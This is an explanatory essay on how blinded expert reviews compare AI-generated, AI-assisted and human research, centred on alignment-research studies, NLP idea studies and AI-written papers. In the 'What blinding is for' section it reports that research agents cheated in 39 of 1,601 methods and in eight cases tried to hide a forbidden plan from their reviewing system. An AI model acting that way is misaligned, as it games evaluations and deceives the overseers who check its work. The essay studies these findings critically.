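# Blinded expert review of AI-assisted and unassisted safety research

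## What is compared, and why experts have to judge it

In a blind review, experts compare pieces of work by scoring them without being told who or what produced each one. This could help show whether AI tools improve AI safety research, where they are already used heavily. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Alignment Is Not Solved* that people there wrote most of their research code by hand at the start of 2025, and that Claude was writing almost all of it by the end of the year. It is harder to tell whether the research improved or there is simply more of it, because much of it has no known correct answers to check against.

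Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out when they don't. Interpretability research studies the numbers a model computes between input and output (its activations) to explain why it behaves as it does. One piece of work often involves both. Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, will state a fact correctly when a user asks plainly, then contradict it when the user adds pressure, for instance by offering a tip for a more welcome answer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked safety researchers to propose fixes for problems like this one. The blog version of their study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, prints one proposal in full. It suggests having the model answer the plain question, then training it to give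 the same answer to the pressured version, concentrating on the prompts where pressure changes its answer. A proposal like this, a few pages long with a training objective, data sources and settings, is a typical output of alignment research.

The case for the recipe rests partly on an interpretability finding. Alex Irpan and colleagues copied the model's activations from a run on the plain prompt into a run on the pressured one, and the model's rate of resisting the pressure rose from 49% to 86%. The proposer took this as a sign that the model still holds the right belief and that the pressure stops it from expressing that belief. Anyone with the model and a graphics card can check the 86%, but that wouldn't settle the interpretation. The copied activations may just carry the answer across, in which case the result is weak evidence of what the model believes under pressure.

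### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Checking the percentage is a crisp task, while interpreting it is a fuzzy one. The terms come from an essay by Leike, and *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines them. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, so people can verify the result and experts reliably agree on what is correct. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether somebody has done it well. Working out what a paper's results imply is fuzzy. Most tasks lie somewhere between the extremes, and fuzzy tasks can be easy. Almost everyone can tell whether a photo contains a bus, for example, though nobody can write down exact rules for deciding.

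Research on making models more capable can mostly be checked by measurement. A researcher has an idea, trains a model and runs a benchmark. Even a vague question, such as whether a research idea is any good, is eventually answered by whether the idea improves the benchmark. *Automating Alignment May Be Harder Than Automating Capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) argues that alignment may have no equivalent. Alignment researchers want to know whether a very powerful model would do something terrible once it is out in the world, but they can't release it to find out. Griffin compares this to testing a drug. Giving it to a patient is very informative but possibly fatal, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what would happen in a body.

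Alignment researchers rely on indirect evidence. They run behavioural tests, read signals from the model's internals, try to provoke bad behaviour, and test techniques on weaker models. Each of these can produce a precise number, but drawing a conclusion from it about the model that matters takes a judgement call, and usually several. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even automated red teaming, where an AI system tries to make another one misbehave, involves choices about which behaviours to look for, how to set up the scenario and how to interpret what happened.

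In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that most experimental alignment work resembles ordinary science, where experts often face fuzzy questions, such as whether an experiment was well run or what to try next. They still have a fairly good record because further experiments correct them. He worries more about conceptual research, such as identifying threats or planning an overall safety strategy for systems that nobody has built, because people reach a view by thinking and arguing and don't get to see the answer afterwards.

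### What a benchmark can settle

Anthropic has published two studies of AI agents doing alignment research, both on problems chosen to be well defined. The April 2026 study used weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model is trained using only a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Results were scored by "performance gap recovered", so no expert panel was needed to compare the human and AI results. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

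Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company picked the problem because it has a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. Even on this problem, the score needs careful interpretation. The agents developed their methods on data about which chat responses people prefer. Their best method scored 0.94 when the researchers applied it to mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human result. When the researchers applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gave an improvement of half a point, which is within the noise.

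The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues comes closest so far to a contest between AI and a sizeable group of safety researchers. It covers ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to develop training methods for a small open model. Each agent wrote up a method, trained the model for about half an hour, got a score and tried again.

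On each benchmark the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.80 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall result is the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, so a method gets zero if it leaves the model's score on any one of them unchanged. A method also gets zero if it clearly damages the model's mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

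The team collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The team implemented every idea as written and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the best automated method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

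Chen and colleagues nonetheless do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted a design without ever seeing a score, whereas the agents saw every score and revised. The agents' figure is also the best from roughly 150 scored methods, and because the scores are noisy, the best one will look better than it really is. They add that their 28 participants may not be the strongest in the field, and that people at the leading laboratories might do better with more time and more at stake.

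The lack of iteration seems to matter most, because a proposal that fixes two benchmarks but does nothing for a third scores zero. Its author would have noticed the failure on the first run and quite possibly fixed it. On deception, the best human idea and the best automated one share a core mechanism, which is to train the model towards its own honest answers. The study shows that fast, cheap trial and error beats a single careful guess (an agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, a researcher $150), but it leaves open whose ideas were better.

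Some questions also still require judgment. The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check let them through because drops of that size were within the margin of error. The benchmarks can't determine whether making a model somewhat less deceptive justifies making it somewhat worse at following instructions. In a side experiment, the team restricted the agents to ideas that an AI judge rated as surprising. On sycophancy, the resulting method beat the ordinary one on the benchmarks but did worse in an open-ended audit, where another model invents new scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour. Someone has to decide which measurement to believe.

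### Assisted, unassisted and alone

The 28 researchers were free to use AI assistants to search for papers and write up their proposals, as long as the concept was their own. It isn't obvious whether these proposals count as unassisted, because the ideas had to come from the researchers but the reading and writing could involve AI. The rule is sensible for what Chen and colleagues wanted, which was a fair picture of what a researcher would propose. It would be a poor rule for measuring what AI adds, because both the assisted and unassisted groups would have had some help from AI.

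A stricter rule is also a problem because few people still work without AI. Leike mentions an informal poll in which alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. A study with a total ban therefore compares assisted researchers with people who are out of practice at working without AI. A study with a looser ban compares heavy AI use with light use, and will probably find a smaller difference. Either can be defensible, but the investigators need to state which stages the ban covers (search, ideas, code, prose) and how they enforced it.

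"AI alone" needs the same care, because humans contributed to the agents' work. In the April study, the agents started with the humans' baseline code, and the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. Agents without these directions quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost triple the human score. In both studies, humans also chose the problem and the benchmarks, which is arguably the least well-defined part of the research.

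With those definitions in hand, it is possible to separate three comparisons that people often run together.

Comparing researchers who have AI with researchers who don't shows what the tool adds to their work, which is usually what a research manager or funder wants to know. The two groups have to be alike in everything else, ideally through random assignment.

Comparing AI alone with people shows whether AI can do the job by itself. Both Anthropic studies make this comparison, though not in a pure form, as already described.

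Comparing AI alone with people who use AI shows whether the person still contributes anything. The evidence on this is mixed. Chen and colleagues ran 30 teams of agents that began from a human researcher's idea and 30 that chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. But the researcher supplied only one idea, which the agents were free to drop after a fair try. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out AI research from start to finish, reports that the best results still come from agents working with human researchers, and that people matter most in coming up with ideas. The agents' task in that study was to create benchmarks. People plausibly add a good deal when the work is deciding what to measure and little when the measure is already set, but two studies are limited evidence for this.

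Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. If agents write better research proposals than unassisted researchers, researchers with AI might still do much better than the agents, or they might do worse because they keep overruling good suggestions.

### What blinding is for, and what a blind score measures

Without a benchmark, reviewers have to make the comparison. For example, a reviewer might be given the two best deception proposals, one by a person and one by an agent, which agree on the main mechanism. The person's proposal concentrates training on prompts where the model gives in to pressure. The agent's proposal pairs true and false statements in otherwise identical prompts, so that the model learns to respond to the truth of the statement and not to the pressure. A reviewer could reasonably prefer either, but one who knows which is which may let that decide the score,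 marking the agent's proposal down as machine filler or up because it is impressive for a machine. Blinding is meant to keep this knowledge from affecting the scores, so that a difference between the two groups reflects the proposals themselves.

Blinding removes some legitimate evidence. Carlsmith distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it, and notes that people normally do both. A reader often has good reason to think a colleague was honestly trying to do good research, but that kind of evidence is harder to come by for an AI. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in eight of those the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the system that reviewed its proposals. A reviewer who knew that an agent had written a proposal might look harder for cheating, which a blinded reviewer has no reason to do. Blind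 scores are a good guide to which document experts think is better, but it makes sense to find out where a document came from before deciding whether to act on it.

Blinding removes errors that come from reviewers' beliefs about the author, but their scores are still opinions and can still reflect fashions within the field or mistakes about what works. Carlsmith observes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a claim that an AI produces expert-level work depends on which experts judge it. A different panel might well have ranked the same proposals differently. Bowkis and colleagues argue that expert judgement is systematically flawed on some alignment tasks, in which case a larger panel wouldn't help.

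In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full write-up of the April study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions where the researchers had expected failure. The researchers know the problem about as well as anybody, but if they had scored the directions in advance with the names hidden, they would presumably have marked many of the good ones down. Experiments corrected them on that task, but there is no experiment to correct experts' judgment of a proposal for assessing the safety of a model that doesn't exist yet.

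## Blind reviews of AI-generated ideas and papers against human ones

The most careful blind comparisons of AI and human research come from natural-language processing (NLP). The field is fairly close to alignment research because much of it now studies how language models behave, and some of the ideas compared are about safety.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* whether a language model could come up with research ideas as good as those of working researchers. Other researchers have since reused the study's code and ideas, so the details of its design affect later work too.

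### Writing and disguising the ideas

The Stanford University team recruited 49 people to write ideas and 79 to review them. Of these, 24 did both, but nobody reviewed their own idea. Most of the writers were PhD students, and everyone recruited had at least one paper at a major AI venue. Each writer had ten days to submit one idea and was paid $300, plus $1,000 if the idea was among the five that reviewers scored highest. Writers spent an average of 5.5 hours on their ideas.

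Si and colleagues worried that an AI choosing its own topics would drift towards low-risk ones, and that reviewers would then be judging its choice of topic. So each writer picked one of seven topics (bias, coding, safety, multilingual models, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty), and the AI had to produce an idea on the same topic. Five of the 49 human ideas were about safety. Every idea also had to involve prompting, which means changing the instructions a model gets or the steps it works through, usually without retraining it. This made the projects feasible to carry out later, but it also limits the study to fairly small-scale research.

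The writers and the AI filled in the same template, which covered a title, the problem, the motivation, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. The AI ideas came from a pipeline built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model from June 2024. The pipeline retrieved up to 120 related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200. Claude expanded these into full proposals, then judged them against each other in pairs over five rounds. The winning proposals went to the reviewers.

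Si also chose the best of the AI's proposals by hand, to see how good the AI's ideas could look with a better judge. This produced another group of 49 ideas, 17 of which the AI had also picked.

A shared template still leaves clues about who wrote what. People may write more informally, or show that they know the field by adding examples and implementation details. Si and colleagues therefore prompted a language model to rewrite every idea, human and AI, in one style and format without changing the content. Because this could easily damage a human idea by accident, Si checked every human proposal by hand for missing content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones after the rewrite were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

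That check is reassuring but weak. If the experts made 20 guesses, for instance, a score of 50% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The rewrite probably left some differences between the AI and human ideas. The AI ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. Titles may also have revealed the source. The AI's included "Conceptual Pivot Prompting" and "Adaptive Semantic Masking", while one human idea was titled "Abstaining With Multilingual Knowledge". Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, later ran a lighter version of the Stanford pipeline and trained a simple word-counting program to separate its titles from those of human papers. The program was right 94.2% of the time. This doesn't show that the reviewers could tell the ideas apart, because people who aren't looking for a pattern may not notice one, but some reviewers may well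 have guessed which ideas were the AI's.

### What the reviewers thought

Of the 79 reviewers, 72 had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. Each reviewed two to seven ideas on topics they had chosen, including at least one human and one AI idea. They scored each idea from 1 to 10 on five criteria, using a form that defined the scores, and gave a written reason for each score. The team collected 298 reviews, which took an average of 32 minutes each.

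| Criterion | Human ideas | AI ideas, AI's picks | AI ideas, Si's picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The statistical significance of these gaps depends partly on what counts as a data point, and Si and colleagues analyzed the scores in three ways. When every review counts separately, both AI groups beat the human ideas on novelty and excitement, and Si's picks also win on overall score. But two reviews of the same idea aren't independent, because a good idea raises both scores. When the reviews of each idea are averaged, leaving 49 data points per group, both AI groups still lead on novelty, but only Si's picks lead on excitement, and their overall lead just misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06). The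 team also compared each reviewer's own scores for AI and human ideas, which removes differences between harsh and lenient reviewers. In that comparison, the AI's picks led by 0.94 points on novelty and 0.73 on excitement, with no reliable difference in overall score.

Reviewers rated the AI-generated ideas as more novel than the human ones in every test, but no test showed a reliable difference in feasibility or expected effectiveness. The overall result depends on who selected the ideas. These findings support a much weaker claim than that AI has better ideas than experts.

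The overall scores also correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers often complained that the AI ideas were vague about implementation, used unsuitable datasets or left out obvious baselines (the existing methods a new one should beat). One proposal involved retraining BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, which would take a great many graphics cards. Reviewers found the human ideas more practical and closer to existing work, but often rather incremental.

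The reviewers didn't agree with each other much. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers in half, used one half to find the top and bottom quarters of ideas, and checked how often the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The equivalent figure is 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers about language models at ICLR 2024, both major machine-learning conferences. Reviewers there could look at results, which the Stanford reviewers had to imagine. With agreement this low, the score of any single idea is mostly noise, but an average over 49 ideas can still be informative as long as the reviewers don't all make the same mistake.

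The human ideas were probably not the writers' best either. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on, which is roughly in the middle. The AI ideas had won a tournament, so the study compares an AI's top-ranked ideas with fairly ordinary ideas from PhD students. Si and colleagues knew this was a problem and registered a plan to compare AI ideas with papers accepted at EMNLP 2024, a leading NLP conference, which would be a much harder test.

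Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old. The agents in the August 2026 study of alignment failures ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could test and revise their ideas, which the Stanford pipeline could not do. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) found that an AI reviewer gave steadily higher scores to papers from their automated research system as they swapped in newer models. AI ideas still seem to lack variety, however. Only about 5% of the 4,000 ideas per topic were distinct in 2024, and in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) report that AI ideas still cluster around particular kinds of opportunity while human papers spread more widely.

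Some newer blind ratings cover only AI-generated work. In *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* (Dong, Li and Lin, 2026), 12 experts rated proposals from seven AI systems, including a rebuilt version of the Stanford pipeline, with no human proposals among them. Such ratings can show which system is better, but not whether any of them matches a researcher.

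### Carrying the ideas out

The Stanford group had restricted the ideas to projects that needed few resources so that it could test them by having researchers carry them out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) describes that test. The group recruited 66 researchers, and 43 finished. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. Of those who finished, 19 carried out a human idea and 24 an AI idea. Six of the 43 projects were about safety, four of them with AI ideas.

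The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the method, and had to record every change. Each submitted code and a short paper of at least four pages. A panel of 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code, using a form that closely matched the earlier one.

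| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The human ideas' scores held steady on every criterion except overall quality, which fell by 0.6 points. The AI ideas lost between one and two points on all four criteria, and the difference between the human and AI score changes is statistically significant on each.

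The AI ideas lost the lead they had at the idea stage, but it is unclear whether they finished behind. The human projects scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality when each review is counted separately. None of these differences is significant when each project is counted once, which is the more defensible choice. Si and colleagues acknowledge that 43 projects are too few to confirm their original hypothesis that the two groups would score differently.

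Part of the explanation is that some AI ideas called for more time or money than was available. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which was a large part of why reviewers found it exciting. The person who carried it out replaced the human raters with a language model to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised this. Six AI ideas and no human ones were changed in this way. But leaving out those six doesn't change the conclusions, and the two groups needed about the same number of changes overall (3.1 per AI idea and 2.9 per human idea).

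Reviewers' assumptions about the proposals seem to matter more. Many scored the AI ideas as if the experiments would succeed. One remarked that everything depended on the results, and that there might be no paper if the method failed. Once there was a paper, reviewers could see whether the method worked. "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for example, did little better than a basic prompt asking the model to be empathetic. Reviewers also noticed missing baselines, odd metrics and high computing costs, which they had mostly overlooked in the proposals.

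This fits the earlier correlations, since reviewers who base overall scores on excitement and mostly ignore feasibility will overrate ideas that sound exciting but don't work. Scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases, and the AI ideas reviewers found most exciting as proposals tended, if anything, to become less exciting papers.

The true drop may be somewhat smaller than the published one, because people spent about a fifth more time on the human ideas (an average of 113 hours, compared with 94 for the AI ideas). But reviewers rated the two groups as equally faithful to the original idea and equal in code quality, which suggests that the extra hours didn't matter much.

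Luck is probably a bigger issue. The AI ideas that were later executed had led the human ones by 1.17 points on expected effectiveness, but across all the ideas the lead was only about 0.4. The reviewers agreed so little that some of the extra lead was probably noise, which wouldn't carry over to a new panel. Even if the true lead was only 0.4, though, the AI ideas ended up 0.66 points behind, so luck is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

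### Copied ideas

Gupta and Pruthi argue that the Stanford reviewers sometimes didn't recognise the originals of copied ideas, and so couldn't mark those ideas down for copying. They asked 13 experts to assume that each of 50 AI-written documents was plagiarised and to look for the source, rather than review it in the ordinary way. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents, which were new proposals made with the Stanford code on topics the experts knew well. Four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers from the first version of The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up.

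The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers point for point). A 4 meant that much of the method was a mix of two or three earlier papers. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed. They confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure is 36% if it includes cases where they couldn't reach the authors.

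Two of the four Stanford examples were among the confirmed cases. The clearest is "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal for estimating how confident a language model is in its answer. It matches a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun step by step, with new names for the parts, so that a "weighted adjacency matrix" becomes a "resonance graph". Lin, Trivedi and Sun agreed that it was the same method. The blind reviewers had given the proposal an average of 6 overall, above the 4.85 average for the AI's picks.

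This is a serious objection to the novelty result, the strongest finding of the 2024 study, but it has a large gap because Gupta and Pruthi didn't put any human proposals through the same search. PhD students also rework existing methods, sometimes without knowing it. One Stanford reviewer complained that a human idea was nearly the same as a published method with one extra step. If the same search found that 20% of the human ideas were copies, the AI's 24% would look much less unusual. The experts were also asked to look for copying, which gave them an incentive to find it, and in four cases the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the score by two points or more.

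Si answered Gupta and Pruthi's questions while they were doing their study, but the execution study, published four months later, doesn't address their charge. The 2024 data come closest to a defence. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to an existing paper to argue that an idea wasn't new. So the reviewers did consider precedents, but they still missed some, and half an hour is a short time to search the literature for a method whose parts have been renamed.

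Software wasn't much help either. The Stanford pipeline had Claude search for similar papers and compare them with each proposal, but this check rejected only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested this kind of check on proposals they had told a model to copy from real papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the copy 89% of the time when given the source paper, but only 51% of the time when it had to search for the source. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies they gave it. The test suggests that the main difficulty is finding the source, though newer models may well search better.

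How much copying matters depends on the purpose of the review. A laboratory that wants a less deceptive model can use a borrowed method if it works and the laboratory hasn't already tried it. An undetected copy makes the result wrong for a funder who wants new ideas, or for anyone using the novelty score to measure what AI can contribute.

### Whole papers

Blind review of a finished paper removes some of the guesswork of reviewing a proposal, because reviewers can read the results. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) submitted three papers generated by a later version of Sakana's system to an ICLR 2025 workshop. The organisers agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions were AI-written, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, which placed it in about the top 45% of submissions and above the average acceptance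 threshold. The other two fell below the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper, as they had planned to do whatever the outcome.

The successful paper reports that penalising large jumps between a model's internal representations at successive steps did not make the model better at recombining things it had already learned. Reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the method should have worked. Yamada and colleagues checked the paper themselves and found further problems, including wrong figure captions and a possible overlap between datasets.

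Headlines saying that an AI paper had passed peer review are true, but the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so passing doesn't prove much. If the three AI papers had been as good as typical human ones, about two should have been accepted, but only one was. That isn't evidence that they were worse, since three ordinary papers would do that badly about one time in five. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", also asked for results where things hadn't worked, which suits a system whose ideas often fail. The main ICLR conference accepted 32% of submissions that year, and the team judged in its own, unblinded review that none of the three papers was good enough for it.

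Selection affects the AI side too. Yamada and colleagues chose the most promising outputs at each stage, judging whether the idea suited the workshop, the code ran correctly and the formatting was right. They point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with many others. The reviewers' scores therefore describe the best papers the team could find, not the system's typical output.

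In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared AI-generated papers with published human ones. Ten experts, each with more than five years of experience as a first author on AI in healthcare, scored 20 papers without knowing their origin. An automated system built on models such as GPT-5 generated five of them. The other 15 were human papers, five each from the medical imaging and bioinformatics conferences MICCAI, ISBI and BIBM. All 20 were about detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Wu and colleagues removed the original templates, fonts and layouts from the human papers.

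The experts scored the AI papers similarly to the human ones on novelty, coherence, clarity and reproducibility, but slightly lower on coverage, meaning how thorough the experiments were (3.44 against 3.68 out of 5). The paper also reports scores from an AI reviewer, which gave the AI papers 4.60 out of 10, compared with 4.86 for MICCAI, 4.06 for BIBM and 3.74 for ISBI. The AI reviewer's scores, rather than the experts', are the clearest basis for the claim that the AI papers beat those from ISBI and BIBM.

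The choice of human papers could favour either side. They had all passed peer review, and Wu and colleagues gave priority to highly cited ones, which should make them strong competition. But highly cited papers tend to be older, and methods that were new when they came out may not impress a reader in 2026. Experts on the topic are also more likely to recognise well-known papers, even without the original fonts. A random sample of recent papers from the same conferences would have avoided most of these problems.

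The comparison least favorable to AI comes from economics. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, compared 912 papers produced by an automated system at the University of Zurich with 41 human papers, nearly all of them from 2025 and 2026, in the *American Economic Review* and one of its sister journals. The human papers won 82.9% of head-to-head matchups. Li attributes about 71% of the gap to the quality of the ideas and 29% to their execution, which appears to be the opposite of the 2024 Stanford result.

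The judges were AI models, not blinded experts, so this evidence is weaker than the Stanford studies in that respect, though it is hard to say by how much. In 2024, Si and colleagues found that the best AI judge they tried agreed with their human reviewers only 53.3% of the time, but the AI reviewer that Yamada and colleagues built agrees with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other. Li's measure of idea quality is also likely to favor papers from prestigious journals, because it comes from models trained to predict how prestigious a paper's journal would be.

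Even so, most of the conflict with the Stanford result probably comes from which AI and human work was compared. The Stanford reviewers compared the AI's best ideas with ideas PhD students had come up with in an afternoon. Li compared everything the Zurich system wrote with papers that had taken years of work and passed some of the toughest referees in economics. Only seven of the 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both idea and execution. Someone who sent only those seven to a blind panel alongside ordinary working papers would probably have reported that AI had caught up with economists.

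## Blind reviews of work people did with AI help

Researchers who use AI rarely submit exactly what the model wrote. They might ask it for ten ideas and discard nine, or write the proposal themselves and have the model look for flaws. Whether the result is better than their unaided work depends on how well they use the model and whether they can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, so scores for AI working alone are a poor guide to how much it helps researchers.

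In the Stanford idea study, reviewers gave higher overall scores to the AI proposals that Si picked by hand than to the ones the AI picked, a small example of a person adding something. By contrast, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which people gained little from using strong models. The team gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks, three of which made up the core of a virus-production workflow. A random half could use the leading chatbots of mid-2025, which beat experts on some biology benchmarks, while the other half had only the ordinary internet. Assessors judged the results blind.

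Four of the 77 AI users completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 others. The AI users tended to get further through the steps, and more of them grew cells (69% against 55%, p = 0.06). On the cloning task, though, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and the AI users requested the right materials about as often as the others. Alignment researchers would probably catch more of a model's mistakes than novices do, but they have less to learn from it, so it's hard to guess how the result would change for them.

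### One student with AI against two without

*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a blind review of AI-assisted research proposals. (This is a different Chen from the one who led the study of alignment failures.) In the experiment, 35 teams of undergraduate and graduate students wrote one-page proposals on 20 set questions in NLP and machine learning, ranging from how to reduce a language model's hallucinations to how to predict house prices. Eighteen teams worked with AI and 17 without it. Each team submitted a first draft and a revised one a week later, for a total of 70 proposals.

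Survey records link 19 students to the AI teams and 31 to the human teams. The records are incomplete, but the AI teams seem to have usually been one student with a model, and the human teams two students. If so, the experiment compares a model with a second student as a research partner. It has no group of students working alone without AI, so it can't show what AI adds to one person's work.

Human reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on novelty, feasibility, detail and clarity, broad applicability, and soundness, and then scored its overall quality. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues also had AI models score the proposals on the same form. The table gives the overall scores, including those from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

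| Judge and draft | Teams with AI | Human teams | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, first draft | 3.39 | 3.29 | +0.10 |
| Human reviewers, second draft | 3.52 | 3.53 | −0.01 |
| Human reviewers, both drafts | 3.45 | 3.41 | +0.04 |
| GPT-4.1, both drafts | 3.94 | 3.76 | +0.18 |

The human reviewers saw almost no difference (+0.04, 95% interval −0.31 to +0.40). The proposals' scores had a standard deviation of about half a point, so the data are compatible with AI teams being noticeably worse or a good deal better. On the individual criteria, the AI teams did better on soundness (+0.25) and novelty (+0.19) and worse on feasibility (−0.22), broad applicability (−0.16) and detail (−0.11). The novelty and feasibility differences are in the same direction as the Stanford study's, but all five intervals include zero, so these differences could easily be noise.

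Revision made a clearer difference than AI help did. Second drafts scored 0.18 points higher than first drafts (95% interval 0.07 to 0.30), more than four times the gap between the human and AI teams. The human teams gained 0.24 points and the AI teams 0.13, though a difference of that size could well be chance (p = 0.58). A study that collects only one draft might therefore measure the benefit of AI help when it is largest, before the unassisted teams have had time to catch up. This is speculative given these numbers, but it would be easy to test.

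It isn't clear whether this review was blind, because Chen, Pradhan and colleagues don't report what the human reviewers knew about how each proposal was produced. Reviewers who knew which teams used AI might have scored those teams too low or too high, hiding a real advantage or deficit. Even reviewers who weren't told might have been able to tell, since a classifier could correctly guess the type of team about two times in three. The paper also doesn't report how many reviewers there were, which AI the students used or how teams ended up with it.

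An even bigger problem is that AI teams and human teams worked on the same question in only one of the 20 cases. A reviewer reading several proposals on one question was therefore almost always comparing AI teams with each other or human teams with each other. Reviewers also ranked the proposals on each question, which is often more reliable than scoring them, but these rankings are almost useless for comparing the two kinds of team. If one group got duller questions, its scores would be lower. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues accordingly describe their result as an association and don't claim that AI caused it.

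The authors were also students, and the undergraduates' proposals ranked above the graduates' on questions that both groups tackled. Differences in language background or research experience might explain that. A one-page proposal may also give experienced people little room to show what they know, in which case the format would hide much of how AI helps or harms experts' work.

Using an AI judge can bias such studies. GPT-4.1 gave 94% of the AI teams' proposals an overall score of at least 4, against 76% of the human teams'. The human reviewers had no such preference. The gap between the two kinds of judge was largest on broad applicability, where GPT-4.1 scored the AI teams 0.35 points higher than the human teams and the human reviewers scored them 0.16 points lower. Yet GPT-4.1 looked like a good judge on the usual check, since its scores were 0.48 points from the human average, while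 a single human reviewer's were 0.57 points away.

The evidence for this favouritism is limited. The gap between GPT-4.1 and the humans just misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.059), even though the test treats a team's two drafts as separate proposals. The comparison also covers only one of the study's four AI judges. Still, a laboratory that had used GPT-4.1 instead of human reviewers would have concluded that AI improved the proposals, and the human reviewers would have disagreed.

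### Randomised trials of research writing

Random assignment guards against the AI group starting out with better people or easier questions. A few research teams have now run randomised trials on research writing, though none of the trials were on alignment.

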